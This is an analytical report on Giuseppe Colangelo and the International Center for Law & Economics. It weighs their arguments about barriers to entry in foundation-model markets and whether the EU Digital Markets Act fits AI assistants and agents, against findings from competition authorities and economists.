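# Giuseppe Colangelo on competition in generative AI and foundation model markets

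## Colangelo, ICLE and the dispute over AI competition

Giuseppe Colangelo is an Italian scholar of competition law. Much of his work concerns digital markets and the European Union's rules for them, and it now includes generative AI. Since 2023, competition authorities in Europe and the United States have been asking whether a few large technology companies will dominate generative AI, as they came to dominate web search and app stores. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre to which Colangelo belongs, has argued that the markets are still open to new firms and that early regulation could do harm.

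Colangelo teaches at the University of Basilicata in southern Italy. According to ICLE's *Giuseppe Colangelo Nominated for Two Concurrences Awards in 2026*, a notice about two prizes for writing on competition law, he is a professor of competition law and economics there and holds the Jean Monnet Chair in European Innovation Policy. He is also an adjunct professor at LUISS Guido Carli in Rome and a senior scholar of competition policy at ICLE. Other biographies differ. EPICENTER's *Digital Revival* (2025), a publication from a network of European think tanks, lists him as an associate professor, and ICLE's profile page, *Giuseppe Colangelo*, lists him as an "academic affiliate". A curriculum vitae on the website of COREP, an Italian training consortium, dates that affiliation from 2022. It also lists a Jean Monnet professorship from 2014 to 2017 among his past posts, but ICLE describes the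 chair as current. The two may be separate awards.

Colangelo's signed work gives a fair idea of where he stands on regulation. *The Digital Markets Act and EU Antitrust Enforcement* (Colangelo 2022) came out in March 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which they adopted that September. The DMA is ex ante regulation, which binds certain firms in advance, without proof of harm in the particular case. It calls these firms gatekeepers because they control important routes between businesses and users. Ordinary competition law works ex post, with authorities investigating conduct that has already occurred. The paper objected that the two overlapped so heavily that one company could face several proceedings for the same conduct, under the DMA, under European or national competition law, and under national statutes on economic dependence or on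 large digital firms, such as the one Germany passed in 2021. Colangelo wanted enforcement to be entirely at EU level and the law to cover only the few platforms large enough to orchestrate an ecosystem of other firms' products, but he did not ask legislators to drop the DMA. The paper predates ChatGPT by eight months, so it is not evidence of his views on AI markets.

Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *DOJ Invitation to Comment on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence*, describe ICLE as a "nonprofit, nonpartisan global research and policy center". Its method is law and economics, which judges legal rules by their economic effects, and its stated interest is in keeping competition law tied to clear rules, precedent and evidence. Their description does not cover who funds ICLE or whether any of the companies under discussion are donors, though ICLE may well disclose this elsewhere.

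### The AI supply chain

The AI market is a chain of separate businesses, and much of the dispute depends on which link a claim is about. ICLE's 2026 white paper on AI agents, *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, starts the chain with large clusters of specialised chips that process vast quantities of data in parallel. The cloud comes next. Few AI developers own all the machines they need, so most rent capacity from cloud companies and scale it up or down as the work requires. The industry refers to chips and cloud capacity together as compute. ICLE accepts that a few providers hold most of the cloud business.

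Developers also need data, which they draw from public datasets, material they own or license, records of how people use existing services, and increasingly synthetic data generated by other software. With compute and data, a developer can train a foundation model, a large AI model that has learned from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers then fine-tune the model for particular uses, and model hubs host and distribute the results. Money and skilled staff matter at every stage, and ICLE counts them, along with compute and data, as the four essential building blocks.

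Applications come last and are the part most people see. Some are assistants, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which respond to a request within the limits the user sets. Others are AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user by acting in other software and services. In its 2026 comments to the French competition authority on conversational agents, ICLE wrote that "assistants answer questions, while agents perform tasks". An agent might compare flights, fill in the booking forms and pay for the ticket.

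The layers depend on one another, and some companies work in several at once, which economists call vertical integration. Google makes chips, sells cloud capacity, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Search and Android. A new firm may own its model but rent nearly everything beneath it, sometimes from a company that competes with it for the same users. Authorities therefore scrutinize partnerships between large platforms and AI developers. Such a contract can give a new firm compute it could not otherwise get, but it can also make the firm a weaker competitor.

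Manne and colleagues told the Justice Department that AI consists of many distinct goods and services, some of which compete with products that contain no AI. This matters legally because an authority normally has to define a market, by working out which products customers would accept as substitutes, before it can find that a firm has market power. A company that looks dominant among AI writing tools might have only a small share of the market for all writing tools. The point is sound, but it weakens sweeping optimism as much as sweeping alarm, because if there is no single AI market, a crowd of new chatbots is little evidence about competition in chips. In the 2026 white paper, ICLE is fairly careful about this. It calls competition "vibrant and intense" in downstream markets, those nearest the user, but grants that worries about access to compute, data and skilled labour remain.

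### Two meanings of "contestable"

A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that keeps new firms from competing with those already in a market. Both sides of the dispute use the word "contestable" when they discuss barriers, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

In economic theory, a market is contestable when firms can enter and leave it at almost no cost. Suppose a single company serves a whole market at a cost of 10 per customer and charges 12. A rival with the same costs could enter, charge 11, and leave without loss once the incumbent cut its price. Entry would be worthwhile at any price above 10, so an incumbent that foresees this would charge 10 from the start, even with no competitors in the market. But if entry requires a large outlay that the rival cannot recover (a sunk cost), the rival will enter only if it expects to earn more than that outlay before the incumbent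 responds. The incumbent can then keep its price above cost without attracting entrants. In this theory, the incumbent's power over price depends much more on how much a failed entrant would lose than on how many firms are in the market.

The DMA uses "contestability" differently. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation as a gatekeeper, the EU's General Court took contestability to mean that rivals can get past the barriers that make it hard to enter a market or grow in it, and can compete with the gatekeeper on how good their products are. This definition assumes that barriers exist and makes regulators responsible for lowering them. Colangelo complained in 2022 that the proposed law named contestability and fairness as its aims but defined neither, which left it unclear how any particular duty served them.

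ICLE's papers use both senses of contestability. In its comments to the French authority, ICLE wrote that "Even unsuccessful entry can discipline incumbents in contestable markets", which is the economists' idea. In the white paper, it infers "dynamism and contestability" from the growth of AI services and the number of firms offering them, which is closer to the DMA's sense. The white paper's claim does not support the one about unsuccessful entry. A company that trains a foundation model nobody wants can stop renting chips, but it cannot recover what the training cost. Investors keep funding such training, which shows that newcomers can raise the money to enter but does not show that entry is cheap. An application built on another company's model is much closer to the textbook case of a contestable market. ICLE's remark about unsuccessful entry may well hold for applications, but to apply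 it to foundation models, ICLE would need evidence on how much of an entrant's spending is sunk.

### The official inquiries

According to the timetable in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an initial review on 4 May 2023, took responses until 2 June, and published its report on 18 September. It wanted to understand the market early and settle on principles for its development. The CMA published an update paper on 11 April 2024 and a technical report on 16 April. Later that month, it separately asked for views on AI partnerships.

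The European Commission followed on 9 January 2024 with a call for contributions, which had one set of questions on generative AI and another on virtual worlds, according to Ganado Advocates' *The European Commission Requests Feedback On Competition In The Virtual Worlds* (2024). The Commission asked, among other things, what role data plays in supplying generative AI systems, and set a deadline of 11 March for responses. It also disclosed in its release, which appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, that it was examining agreements between large digital companies and AI developers and checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger law. It published the resulting policy brief on 19 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in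 generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024).

On 23 July 2024, between the call and the brief, the authorities issued a joint statement. Agence Europe's *European, British and American authorities are adopting a common position* lists the signatories as Margrethe Vestager (then the EU's competition commissioner), the CMA, the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They affirmed common principles for protecting competition in AI, and each remained free to decide its own cases.

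They share the worry that large technology firms could extend their existing power into AI. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, summarised the CMA's concern that the few big companies supplying AI developers with computing resources, expertise and ways of making money might use that position to shape AI markets at the expense of fair and open competition. Manne and colleagues quote a similar warning that the FTC gave the US Copyright Office in October 2023. The FTC said that incumbents which control cloud computing and large stores of training data may have an incentive to use them unlawfully to entrench themselves.

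The worry rests on a theory about how digital markets develop. Some services have network effects, meaning that each user benefits more as more people use the service. Some have a data feedback loop, in which use yields data that improves the service, and the better service attracts more use. Where these forces are strong, a market may tip towards one or a few firms that are then hard to displace. A large platform can also favour its own AI product over those of rivals that depend on the platform, which lawyers call self-preferencing. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, feared concentration at every level "from chips to the front end".

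Manne and colleagues replied to the Justice Department that such concerns "may be unwarranted", and that holding large firms back from AI could remove some of the strongest competition the leading AI companies face. They also described enforcers as "champing at the bit". For the most part, enforcers' actions in 2023 and 2024 look more restrained than that. The CMA's review and the Commission's call gathered evidence, and the joint statement set out principles. The scrutiny of partnerships went further, since it could have led to merger proceedings. There were also ex post cases against particular conduct. For example, the Italian competition authority opened an investigation in July 2025 into Meta's placement of its own assistant inside WhatsApp.

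### Who wrote the ICLE papers

The ICLE submissions of 2024 do not list Colangelo as an author. Manne, Auer and Zuniga (2024) wrote *CMA Invitation to Comment on AI Partnerships*, the 9 May response to the CMA. Geoffrey Manne is ICLE's founder and president, Dirk Auer directs its work on competition policy, and Mario Zuniga is a senior scholar there. The same three, with Kristian Stout and Lazar Radic, signed the July comments to the Justice Department. All five also signed the 21 November comments to Japan's competition authority, *JFTC Request for Information and Comments Concerning Generative AI and Competition* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024). Manne, Auer and colleagues also wrote the submission on virtual worlds that ICLE sent to the European Commission in March 2024. No ICLE submission to the Commission's generative AI call or to the CMA's foundation model review has been found,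 though either may exist.

The 2026 papers are harder to attribute. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, which contains the fullest version of the argument, has no byline, but Colangelo may have contributed to it. The white paper cites two of his articles and describes the DMA's duties as "a condensed restatement" of matters from earlier antitrust proceedings. In 2022, Colangelo had called the DMA's prohibitions "effectively a synopsis of past and ongoing antitrust cases". The prize notice also mentions nominations for his writing on AI and the DMA, and *The Archives*, his page of posts on the blog Truth on the Market, includes one on ChatGPT and EU rules. This evidence does not establish authorship, because colleagues at one centre often cite and echo each other. This report therefore attributes the white paper's arguments to ICLE, and attributes to Colangelo only the work he has signed.

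The 2026 papers also overlap. Long stretches of ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a second white paper, are identical to the comments to the French authority. The passages on network effects, data and new entrants also appear, slightly reworded, in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*. The three texts therefore count as a single source for the argument they share.

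## Whether data and computing power keep new firms out

A few firms came to dominate search and social networking, and competition authorities fear that the same will happen with foundation models. In its 2026 white paper, ICLE argues that foundation models lack some of the features that led to this dominance in the older markets.

Chatbots lack strong network effects, since someone who starts using one does little for its other users. ICLE accepts that data feedback loops exist for foundation models, but it thinks they matter less as data becomes more abundant and developers learn to train on smaller datasets and synthetic data. New firms have also been able to get expensive computing power through partnerships with large technology companies, and money from investors. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion.

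ICLE argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have risen as they did if incumbents could easily carry their dominance into AI. It also doubts that one firm will dominate every sector, because people use foundation models for many different purposes.

In its white paper, ICLE concedes that cloud services are concentrated, writes that worries about vertical integration "cannot be dismissed", and allows that records of how people use a service "may prove decisive for contestability". It argues that the barriers are lower than authorities expected, but does not claim that they are low.

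### How much data a newcomer needs

ICLE had argued against the data feedback loop more fully in an earlier submission to Japan's competition authority, the *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024). Manne, Auer and colleagues argue that data has diminishing returns, so having enough matters more than having the most. They rely on two reviews of the empirical literature, one by the economist Catherine Tucker and one by Manne and Auer themselves. Selection can also matter more than volume. A developer that wants good pictures of basketballs may do better with a small set of well-chosen photographs than with a large, cluttered one. The data a newcomer needs may also differ from the data that large platforms hold. Uber, for example, had no customer data when it challenged cab companies that did.

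Their main evidence from AI itself is that the firms with the most data did not win early. Meta had arguably the world's largest collection of real conversations, yet OpenAI had the first great success. In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, while Google's chatbot, Bard, had 19.5 million. This shows that a lead in data does not guarantee an early lead in products. But Google had announced Bard only that February, so the figures are weak evidence of how long OpenAI's advantage would last.

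Manne and colleagues also object on conceptual grounds to calling data a barrier. Firms use data to make products better or cheaper, so in their view the label treats competition itself as a barrier. Abbott and Marar agree in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2026 article from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and treat data as a capital cost like any other. For them, an entry cost is a barrier only if it keeps firms out in a way that leaves consumers worse off than intervention would. That is a defensible test of whether to intervene, but it does not settle whether new firms can enter, since a legitimate cost can still be too high for almost everyone.

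Officials who studied the question were more concerned about data. Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024) wrote *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, the policy brief that followed the European Commission's consultation, though it gives their own views and not the Commission's official position. They report that licences for good publishing and news content cost enough to be a significant barrier, especially for startups without a large platform's money. They also report a general view that synthetic data is useful but cannot fully replace real data. In April 2024 the CMA was a little more hopeful about synthetic data, noting that Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had all used it in recent models, but it left open how far synthetic data would displace other kinds and what it would cost.

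Developers can also make synthetic data by collecting the outputs of a stronger model. Newcomers cannot count on this, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors (Reuters, November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Web data has also become harder to collect. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for foundation models, cites a finding that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Firms that gathered their data before the blocking began have an advantage that later entrants cannot easily copy.

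Even so, data is the stronger part of ICLE's case. Korinek and Vipra are much more worried about concentration than ICLE is, but they agree that user data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit more from new data than the leader if the returns to data fall quickly enough.

ICLE cites Korinek and Vipra on network effects, which they find to be much weaker than on older platforms. But this finding fits a chatbot that only answers questions better than an assistant that connects to other services. Kowalski and colleagues observe that an assistant becomes more attractive as more outside services plug into it. Those services also have reason to favour the assistant with the most users. ICLE itself describes assistants as turning into platforms, and gives the example of OpenAI letting people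 browse and buy products inside ChatGPT. If ICLE is right, assistants could develop the strong network effects that the models lack.

### What a leading model costs

Korinek and Vipra put more weight on cost. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a foundation model, a smaller one to fine-tune it for each use, and then relatively little for each answer. They cite an estimate of 130 million dollars for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and another that compute spending on leading models had grown about 3.09-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable leading model would cost about 3.8 billion dollars in 2026 and 350 billion in 2030. Laboratories seldom publish what they actually spend, so these figures are estimates and projections.

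A market can support only as many developers as can each recover the fixed cost. Suppose developers together earn $40 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $4 billion to stay competitive. Ten firms can break even. If in a year the cost triples to $12 billion while earnings double to $80 billion, only six can, and after another year of the same growth, only four. If this continued, the market would become a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Korinek and Vipra see growing pressure in that direction but accept that the market may grow fast enough to offset it.

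So far revenue has roughly kept pace with the cost of training. They report an estimate of 3 billion dollars for the whole generative AI market in 2023. By July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of 100 billion dollars a year. That is growth of a little over threefold a year, close to the trend in training costs. The two revenue figures measure different things, and neither measures profit. Still, they are consistent with a market in which a few developers lead and their number has neither grown much nor fallen to one.

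Unlike Korinek and Vipra, Kowalski and colleagues consider running costs very high. If they are right, the case for natural monopoly is weaker, because a firm whose costs rise with every customer gains less from size. But a newcomer would also need even more cash. In a March 2024 submission to the Commission, available on the website of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, a group of European civil society organisations argued that hosting a model at a reasonable scale takes either a large reserve of capital or a favourable deal with a cloud company. On this view, public computers for training models would do little for competition unless someone also provided an alternative place to run the models.

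Chips are the most concentrated input. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main chips for AI. Manne and colleagues answer that AMD and Intel sell competing chips, that Google and other large firms design their own, and that a price rise would draw in more manufacturers. They also doubt that Nvidia would refuse to supply AI developers, because it would lose the revenue. Their point about refusal is persuasive, but their point about alternatives is less so, since several of the alternatives belong to the same large firms whose power worries the authorities. A startup that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on a large incumbent, and Google also competes with it in AI.

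Chip supply matters as well as price. Kowalski and colleagues report that the wait for Nvidia's H100 chip fell from nearly twelve months at the end of 2023 to three or four months in 2024. Memory chips have since become scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). A new AI developer without a long-term contract has to compete with phone and computer makers for the rest.

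### What past entry proves

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, when a competitive model cost far less than it does now. Their success shows that entry was possible then. xAI would be a better example for ICLE. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how contestable the market is "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Few people can spend that much, and Musk also owned a social network whose data xAI could use.

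Other entrants gave up. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection in exchange for a licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of leading models played an important part in these deals. Drawing conclusions only from the success of OpenAI and Anthropic leaves out the firms that could not keep up.

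It also treats rivalry among the leaders as a sign that the next firm can join them. The rivalry is real. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points in a ranking built from users' choices between pairs of answers. The ranking converts a lead of Δ points into a probability of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

For 37 points this gives 55.3%, not much better than a coin toss. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Such low prices are excellent for users but can keep out newcomers, who could not expect to recover the sunk cost of training. Korinek and Vipra add that earlier platform markets also went through years of costly rivalry before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

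They also describe a mechanism that older platforms did not have. A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, so its lead may grow. In 2024 Google said that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code, and by December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. No developer has yet pulled far ahead of the others, perhaps because each further step is harder than the last. If one did, the fact that other firms had entered the market years earlier would be no reassurance about competition.

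### When incumbents finance the entrants

ICLE treats partnerships as a way into the market. The CMA counted more than 90 involving Nvidia or one of the largest technology firms. It accepted that such deals might be essential to independent developers, but feared that incumbents could use them to "quash competitive threats". The civil society organisations called the partnerships "lopsided". They argued that a startup that competes too hard with its backer risks losing the money and compute it depends on, and that the backer does not want to damage its own investment.

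Manne, Auer and Zuniga (2024) replied in the *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, sent to the CMA, that minority stakes do not give investors control. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, then worth $18.4 billion, without receiving a board seat. They also argued that such funding helps new firms challenge the market leader.

Google's investment in Anthropic is a good test of both arguments. In April 2026, CNBC reported in an article that ICLE cites that Google would invest up to $40 billion. Earlier that year, Anthropic had reportedly been raising money at a valuation of $350 billion. If Google spent the whole sum on new shares at that price, it would gain about a tenth of the company, which is not control under the test that Manne and colleagues apply.

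The CMA applies a wider test. It worries more about a partnership if one party has power over an essential input, if the models are highly capable, if one party has power in markets where the models could be used, or if one gains influence over what the other develops. Google has chips and a cloud business, and Anthropic expanded its compute agreement with Google and Broadcom in 2026. Anthropic's models are among the best available. Google also controls a leading search engine and the Android operating system, and its Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's. Whether Google gains influence over Anthropic's decisions depends on the terms of the contracts, which can't be inferred from the size of the stake.

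Anthropic has some bargaining power. Amazon invested another $5 billion in the same month, and a firm with two rival backers can use each to negotiate better terms with the other. OpenAI's experience also gives ICLE's position some support. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could "strangle" the company. Microsoft and OpenAI have since restructured their partnership, and OpenAI announced another with Amazon in February 2026. But neither startup has managed without the large incumbents. The Google deal is therefore good evidence that a successful entrant can obtain compute, but poor evidence that a firm the incumbents declined to support could do the same.

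A stake can also be the wrong thing to measure, since Microsoft did not need to buy Inflection's shares to take over the startup's place in the market. Manne and colleagues told the CMA in May 2024 that there was no evidence that Microsoft's deal with Inflection would give it control over the startup's competitive strategy. That September, the Commission took the view that the deal transferred Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots to Microsoft and amounted to a merger. ICLE's November comments to Japan repeated the May passage almost unchanged. The Commission's conclusion was about the legal nature of the deal, not about harm.

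### The market at the end of 2026

ICLE also claims that most large technology firms "do not appear to be serious competitors" in foundation models. It discusses Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Meta, but not Google. In May 2024 Manne and colleagues told the CMA that Gemini had struggled to gain traction, but in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced that Gemini 4 Carbon was the new #1. Since Google also works at the other levels of the supply chain, its presence may matter more to a newcomer than the weakness of the other four.

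The evidence for the claim is also mixed for those four firms. Apple relies on Google's models, but Kowalski and colleagues listed both Amazon and Microsoft in 2024 as firms that offer their own foundation models alongside cloud services. ICLE writes that Microsoft has only recently begun to develop its own models, yet the CMA had already described Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023. Meta, which ICLE thinks has not invested on the scale of the most successful entrants, planned to have computing power equal to 600,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024. At the 30,000 to 40,000 dollars a chip that Kowalski and colleagues report, that would be worth 18 to 24 billion dollars. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent. A popular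 agent doesn't prove that Meta has a leading model, so ICLE may be right that these firms trail. But its authors had warned in 2024 that restraining large firms would remove an important source of competition for OpenAI, and that warning is weaker if these firms are not serious developers.

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two of the three were startups, which supports ICLE's position. Use was more concentrated when last counted. Abbott and Marar put ChatGPT's share of chatbot use in December 2025 at 61.3%, Gemini's at 14.6%, and that of Microsoft's Copilot, which also runs on OpenAI's technology, at 12.6%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. These three alone give about 4,130, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines. Chatbots may not be a market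 in the legal sense, but a newcomer looking for users will find that most already use another firm's chatbot.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best way into the market for firms that cannot afford to train their own. Manne and colleagues quote the economist Susan Athey as suggesting that two or three good ones might be enough to restrain the commercial developers. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the leading models. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of the other open-weight models on 3 December. Moonshot is a startup, but Korinek and Vipra list the Chinese technology giants Alibaba and Tencent among its investors.

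New firms can take this route only while some developer has a reason to give good models away. Korinek and Vipra argue that Meta released its early Llama model openly because it was behind and had no other way to matter in the market. A developer that catches up no longer has that reason. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but in November 2026 it withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

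## Whether the Digital Markets Act fits AI assistants and agents

EU legislators adopted the DMA two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with app stores, search engines and online marketplaces in mind. In its 2026 white paper, ICLE argues that AI assistants and agents could become a new way for businesses and customers to reach each other, and that the Act may be the wrong tool for regulating them. Other scholars think the Act needs an extra category, or that a broad reading of its existing categories would be enough.

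### How the Act works

The DMA covers ten kinds of service, which it calls core platform services. They are online intermediaries (including marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. A company that offers one of these becomes a gatekeeper only when the European Commission designates it. The Commission must find that the company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, that its service is an important gateway between businesses and users, and that its position is entrenched or soon will be.

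A company is presumed to meet these tests if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The user numbers must hold for three years. A company above the thresholds can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate one below them after an investigation.

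A new gatekeeper has six months to comply with its duties. For example, it may not rank its own products above those of rivals and must give other companies' services the same access to its operating system as its own services have. Fines can reach 10% of global sales, or 20% for repeat breaches, according to Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*.

The Commission can enforce these duties without defining a market, establishing dominance or showing that the conduct did harm. Ordinary competition cases involve all three and can be very slow. In 2010 the Commission opened a case about Google favouring its own comparison-shopping service. It imposed a fine in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

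The Act's preamble, as ICLE summarises it, attributes the rise of a few companies to such positions to market features that include extreme economies of scale, very strong network effects, lock-in and vertical integration. The services also connect different groups of customers, such as shoppers and sellers, and people seldom use several rival services at once. Many of the Act's duties address companies with a dual role, which run a marketplace or another intermediary and also compete with the businesses that depend on it.

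### Rules drawn from past cases

Colangelo complained in 2022 that the DMA's prohibitions summarise earlier antitrust cases. The ban on self-preferencing in rankings, for example, closely follows the Google Shopping case. In the white paper, ICLE links nearly every duty to an antitrust investigation into a particular large technology company's conduct. It credits this observation to an early commentary on the proposed law by the economists Cristina Caffarra and Fiona Scott Morton.

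In the white paper, ICLE cites two earlier articles by Colangelo. It cites *Taming Digital Gatekeepers* (2021), written with Marco Cappai, to support its argument that the DMA reflects a view of digital markets centred on the largest technology companies. It cites *Antitrust Unchained* (2023), on the EU's case against self-preferencing, when it describes self-preferencing as a symbol of current worries about online markets.

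When legislators base rules on past cases, they know that the conduct really happens and roughly how it works, but the rules can miss conduct nobody has tried yet. ICLE calls the Act's duties "inherently backward-looking" for this reason. The criticism is stronger for AI agents than for app stores, because there were no cases about agents to draw on. But a duty can also cover situations beyond the dispute that led to it. The Commission has now applied the rule on access to operating systems to AI assistants, although the rule does not mention generative AI.

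### Google, the cloud companies and ChatGPT

AI can come under the DMA when a gatekeeper builds it into a service that the Commission has already designated. The main example is Google, which has built its Gemini models into its Android operating system and its search engine since the Commission designated both in 2023. Even with an excellent model, a rival assistant on an Android phone may be less useful than Gemini if it cannot use the same phone features.

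In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do about this, and in April it published draft measures on Android. It issued two binding decisions on 16 July, according to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026). Google must give other companies' assistants access to Android's system features on equal terms with Gemini and share anonymised search data with rivals. ICLE wrote that spring, while the proceedings were under way, that the data would cover rankings, queries, clicks and views, and that companies whose chatbots offer search could obtain it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

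According to Gizchina, the deadline is the end of 2026 for the search data and June 2027 for Android. Neither date had passed in early December, so it is too soon to know whether the measures will help rival assistants. The Commission is separately monitoring whether AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, comply with the ban on self-preferencing.

ICLE accepts that the DMA can handle such cases. In arguing that barriers to entry are lower than many people expected, it cites the draft Android measures as evidence that the Act is already addressing concerns about vertical integration. But if new firms need these measures to compete on Android, the market is open partly because of ex ante regulation. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that AI markets would stay open without such regulation.

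AI can also come under the Act when the Commission designates a company for providing a service the Act lists. The closest examples are Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent out much of the computing power that AI developers use and also offer AI tools. Neither meets the numerical thresholds, but in June the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for their cloud services (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

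The Commission reasoned that AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU, have led the market for years and appear to have outpaced their competitors in investment. Their customers find it costly to leave. It also described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and found that the two clouds seem to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems. Designation could make it easier for an AI startup to move its data to another cloud, and would restrict how far Amazon and Microsoft could favour their own products.

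The Commission had not announced a final decision by 6 December. In October, Stan relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to designate AWS and Azure in November, though the timing could slip. Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote on 6 December that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designations were coming.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, objects that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates the cloud, and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. In an issue brief, ICLE makes a similar point about the Data Act, which has rules on switching between clouds. ICLE adds that Britain's CMA examined AWS and Azure on a fuller record and chose voluntary commitments instead of designation. It also wants the Commission to provide evidence for any prediction that AI will entrench them.

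That last demand is reasonable, and the final decisions will have to meet it. But the preliminary case also rests on switching costs and years of market leadership, which the Commission can document without making forecasts about AI. The brief is also hard to reconcile with ICLE's white paper, which argues that the DMA's existing provisions can deal with gatekeepers' privileged access to cloud infrastructure, but those provisions bind a cloud service only after the Commission has designated it.

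ChatGPT is harder to fit under the Act because OpenAI was not already a gatekeeper for an older service into which it could build a chatbot. The Act would therefore reach ChatGPT only if it counted as a listed service itself. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with matters such as risk assessments, audits and transparency. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see this as confirming that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

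The decision makes it more plausible that ChatGPT's search function also counts as a search engine under the DMA. Vermeulen and Lemoine put its users at 159.1 million, more than three times the DMA's threshold. OpenAI is clearly worth more than €75 billion, since it raised more than that in March. ChatGPT's search function may be too new to meet the three-year condition, but the Commission could still investigate whether OpenAI will soon hold an entrenched position.

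However, designating ChatGPT as a search engine would leave much of it outside the Act. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that the DSA decision covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that converses. If the Commission split the product the same way under the DMA, the Act might apply when a user asks ChatGPT to find a flight but not when the user asks it to book one. By early December the Commission appeared not to have designated any AI assistant under the DMA.

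### Agents that have nothing of their own to sell

ICLE's main argument is that an AI provider could control access to users without vertical integration or a dual role. Suppose most visitors to a city book their hotels through one company's agent, and the company owns no hotels or travel site. A hotel that the agent never suggests will lose guests, so the company can charge hotels to be suggested. A ban on self-preferencing would make no difference, because the company has no rooms of its own to favour.

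ICLE infers that legislators could not make the DMA fit such companies just by adding AI services to its list, because the new gatekeepers would take on duties designed largely for a different kind of business. ICLE therefore calls for "a distinct competition-policy framework" for AI.

The hotel example exposes a weakness in the Act, but a smaller one than ICLE suggests. A company does not need a dual role to become a gatekeeper. Vertical integration is only one of the factors the Commission weighs, and in 2024 it designated Booking as a gatekeeper, although Booking's website mainly sells rooms in other companies' hotels. Some of the Act's duties also suit a pure intermediary. Gatekeepers must rank products on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions, and the Act's definition of ranking mentions virtual assistants. If the agent counted as a virtual assistant, hotels could object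 to arbitrary treatment even though the company had no hotels.

Hotels would have less protection against high fees for access to a virtual assistant. The DMA requires fair general conditions of access for businesses only to app stores, search engines and social networks, so a company designated for a virtual assistant would not owe hotels this duty. Legislators could fill that gap by adding virtual assistants to the provision, without writing a separate framework.

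ICLE also argues on economic grounds that AI services do not belong on the Digital Markets Act's list of core platform services if they lack the features of the services already there. But most of its evidence concerns foundation models, whereas legislators would add assistants and agents, whose network effects may prove stronger.

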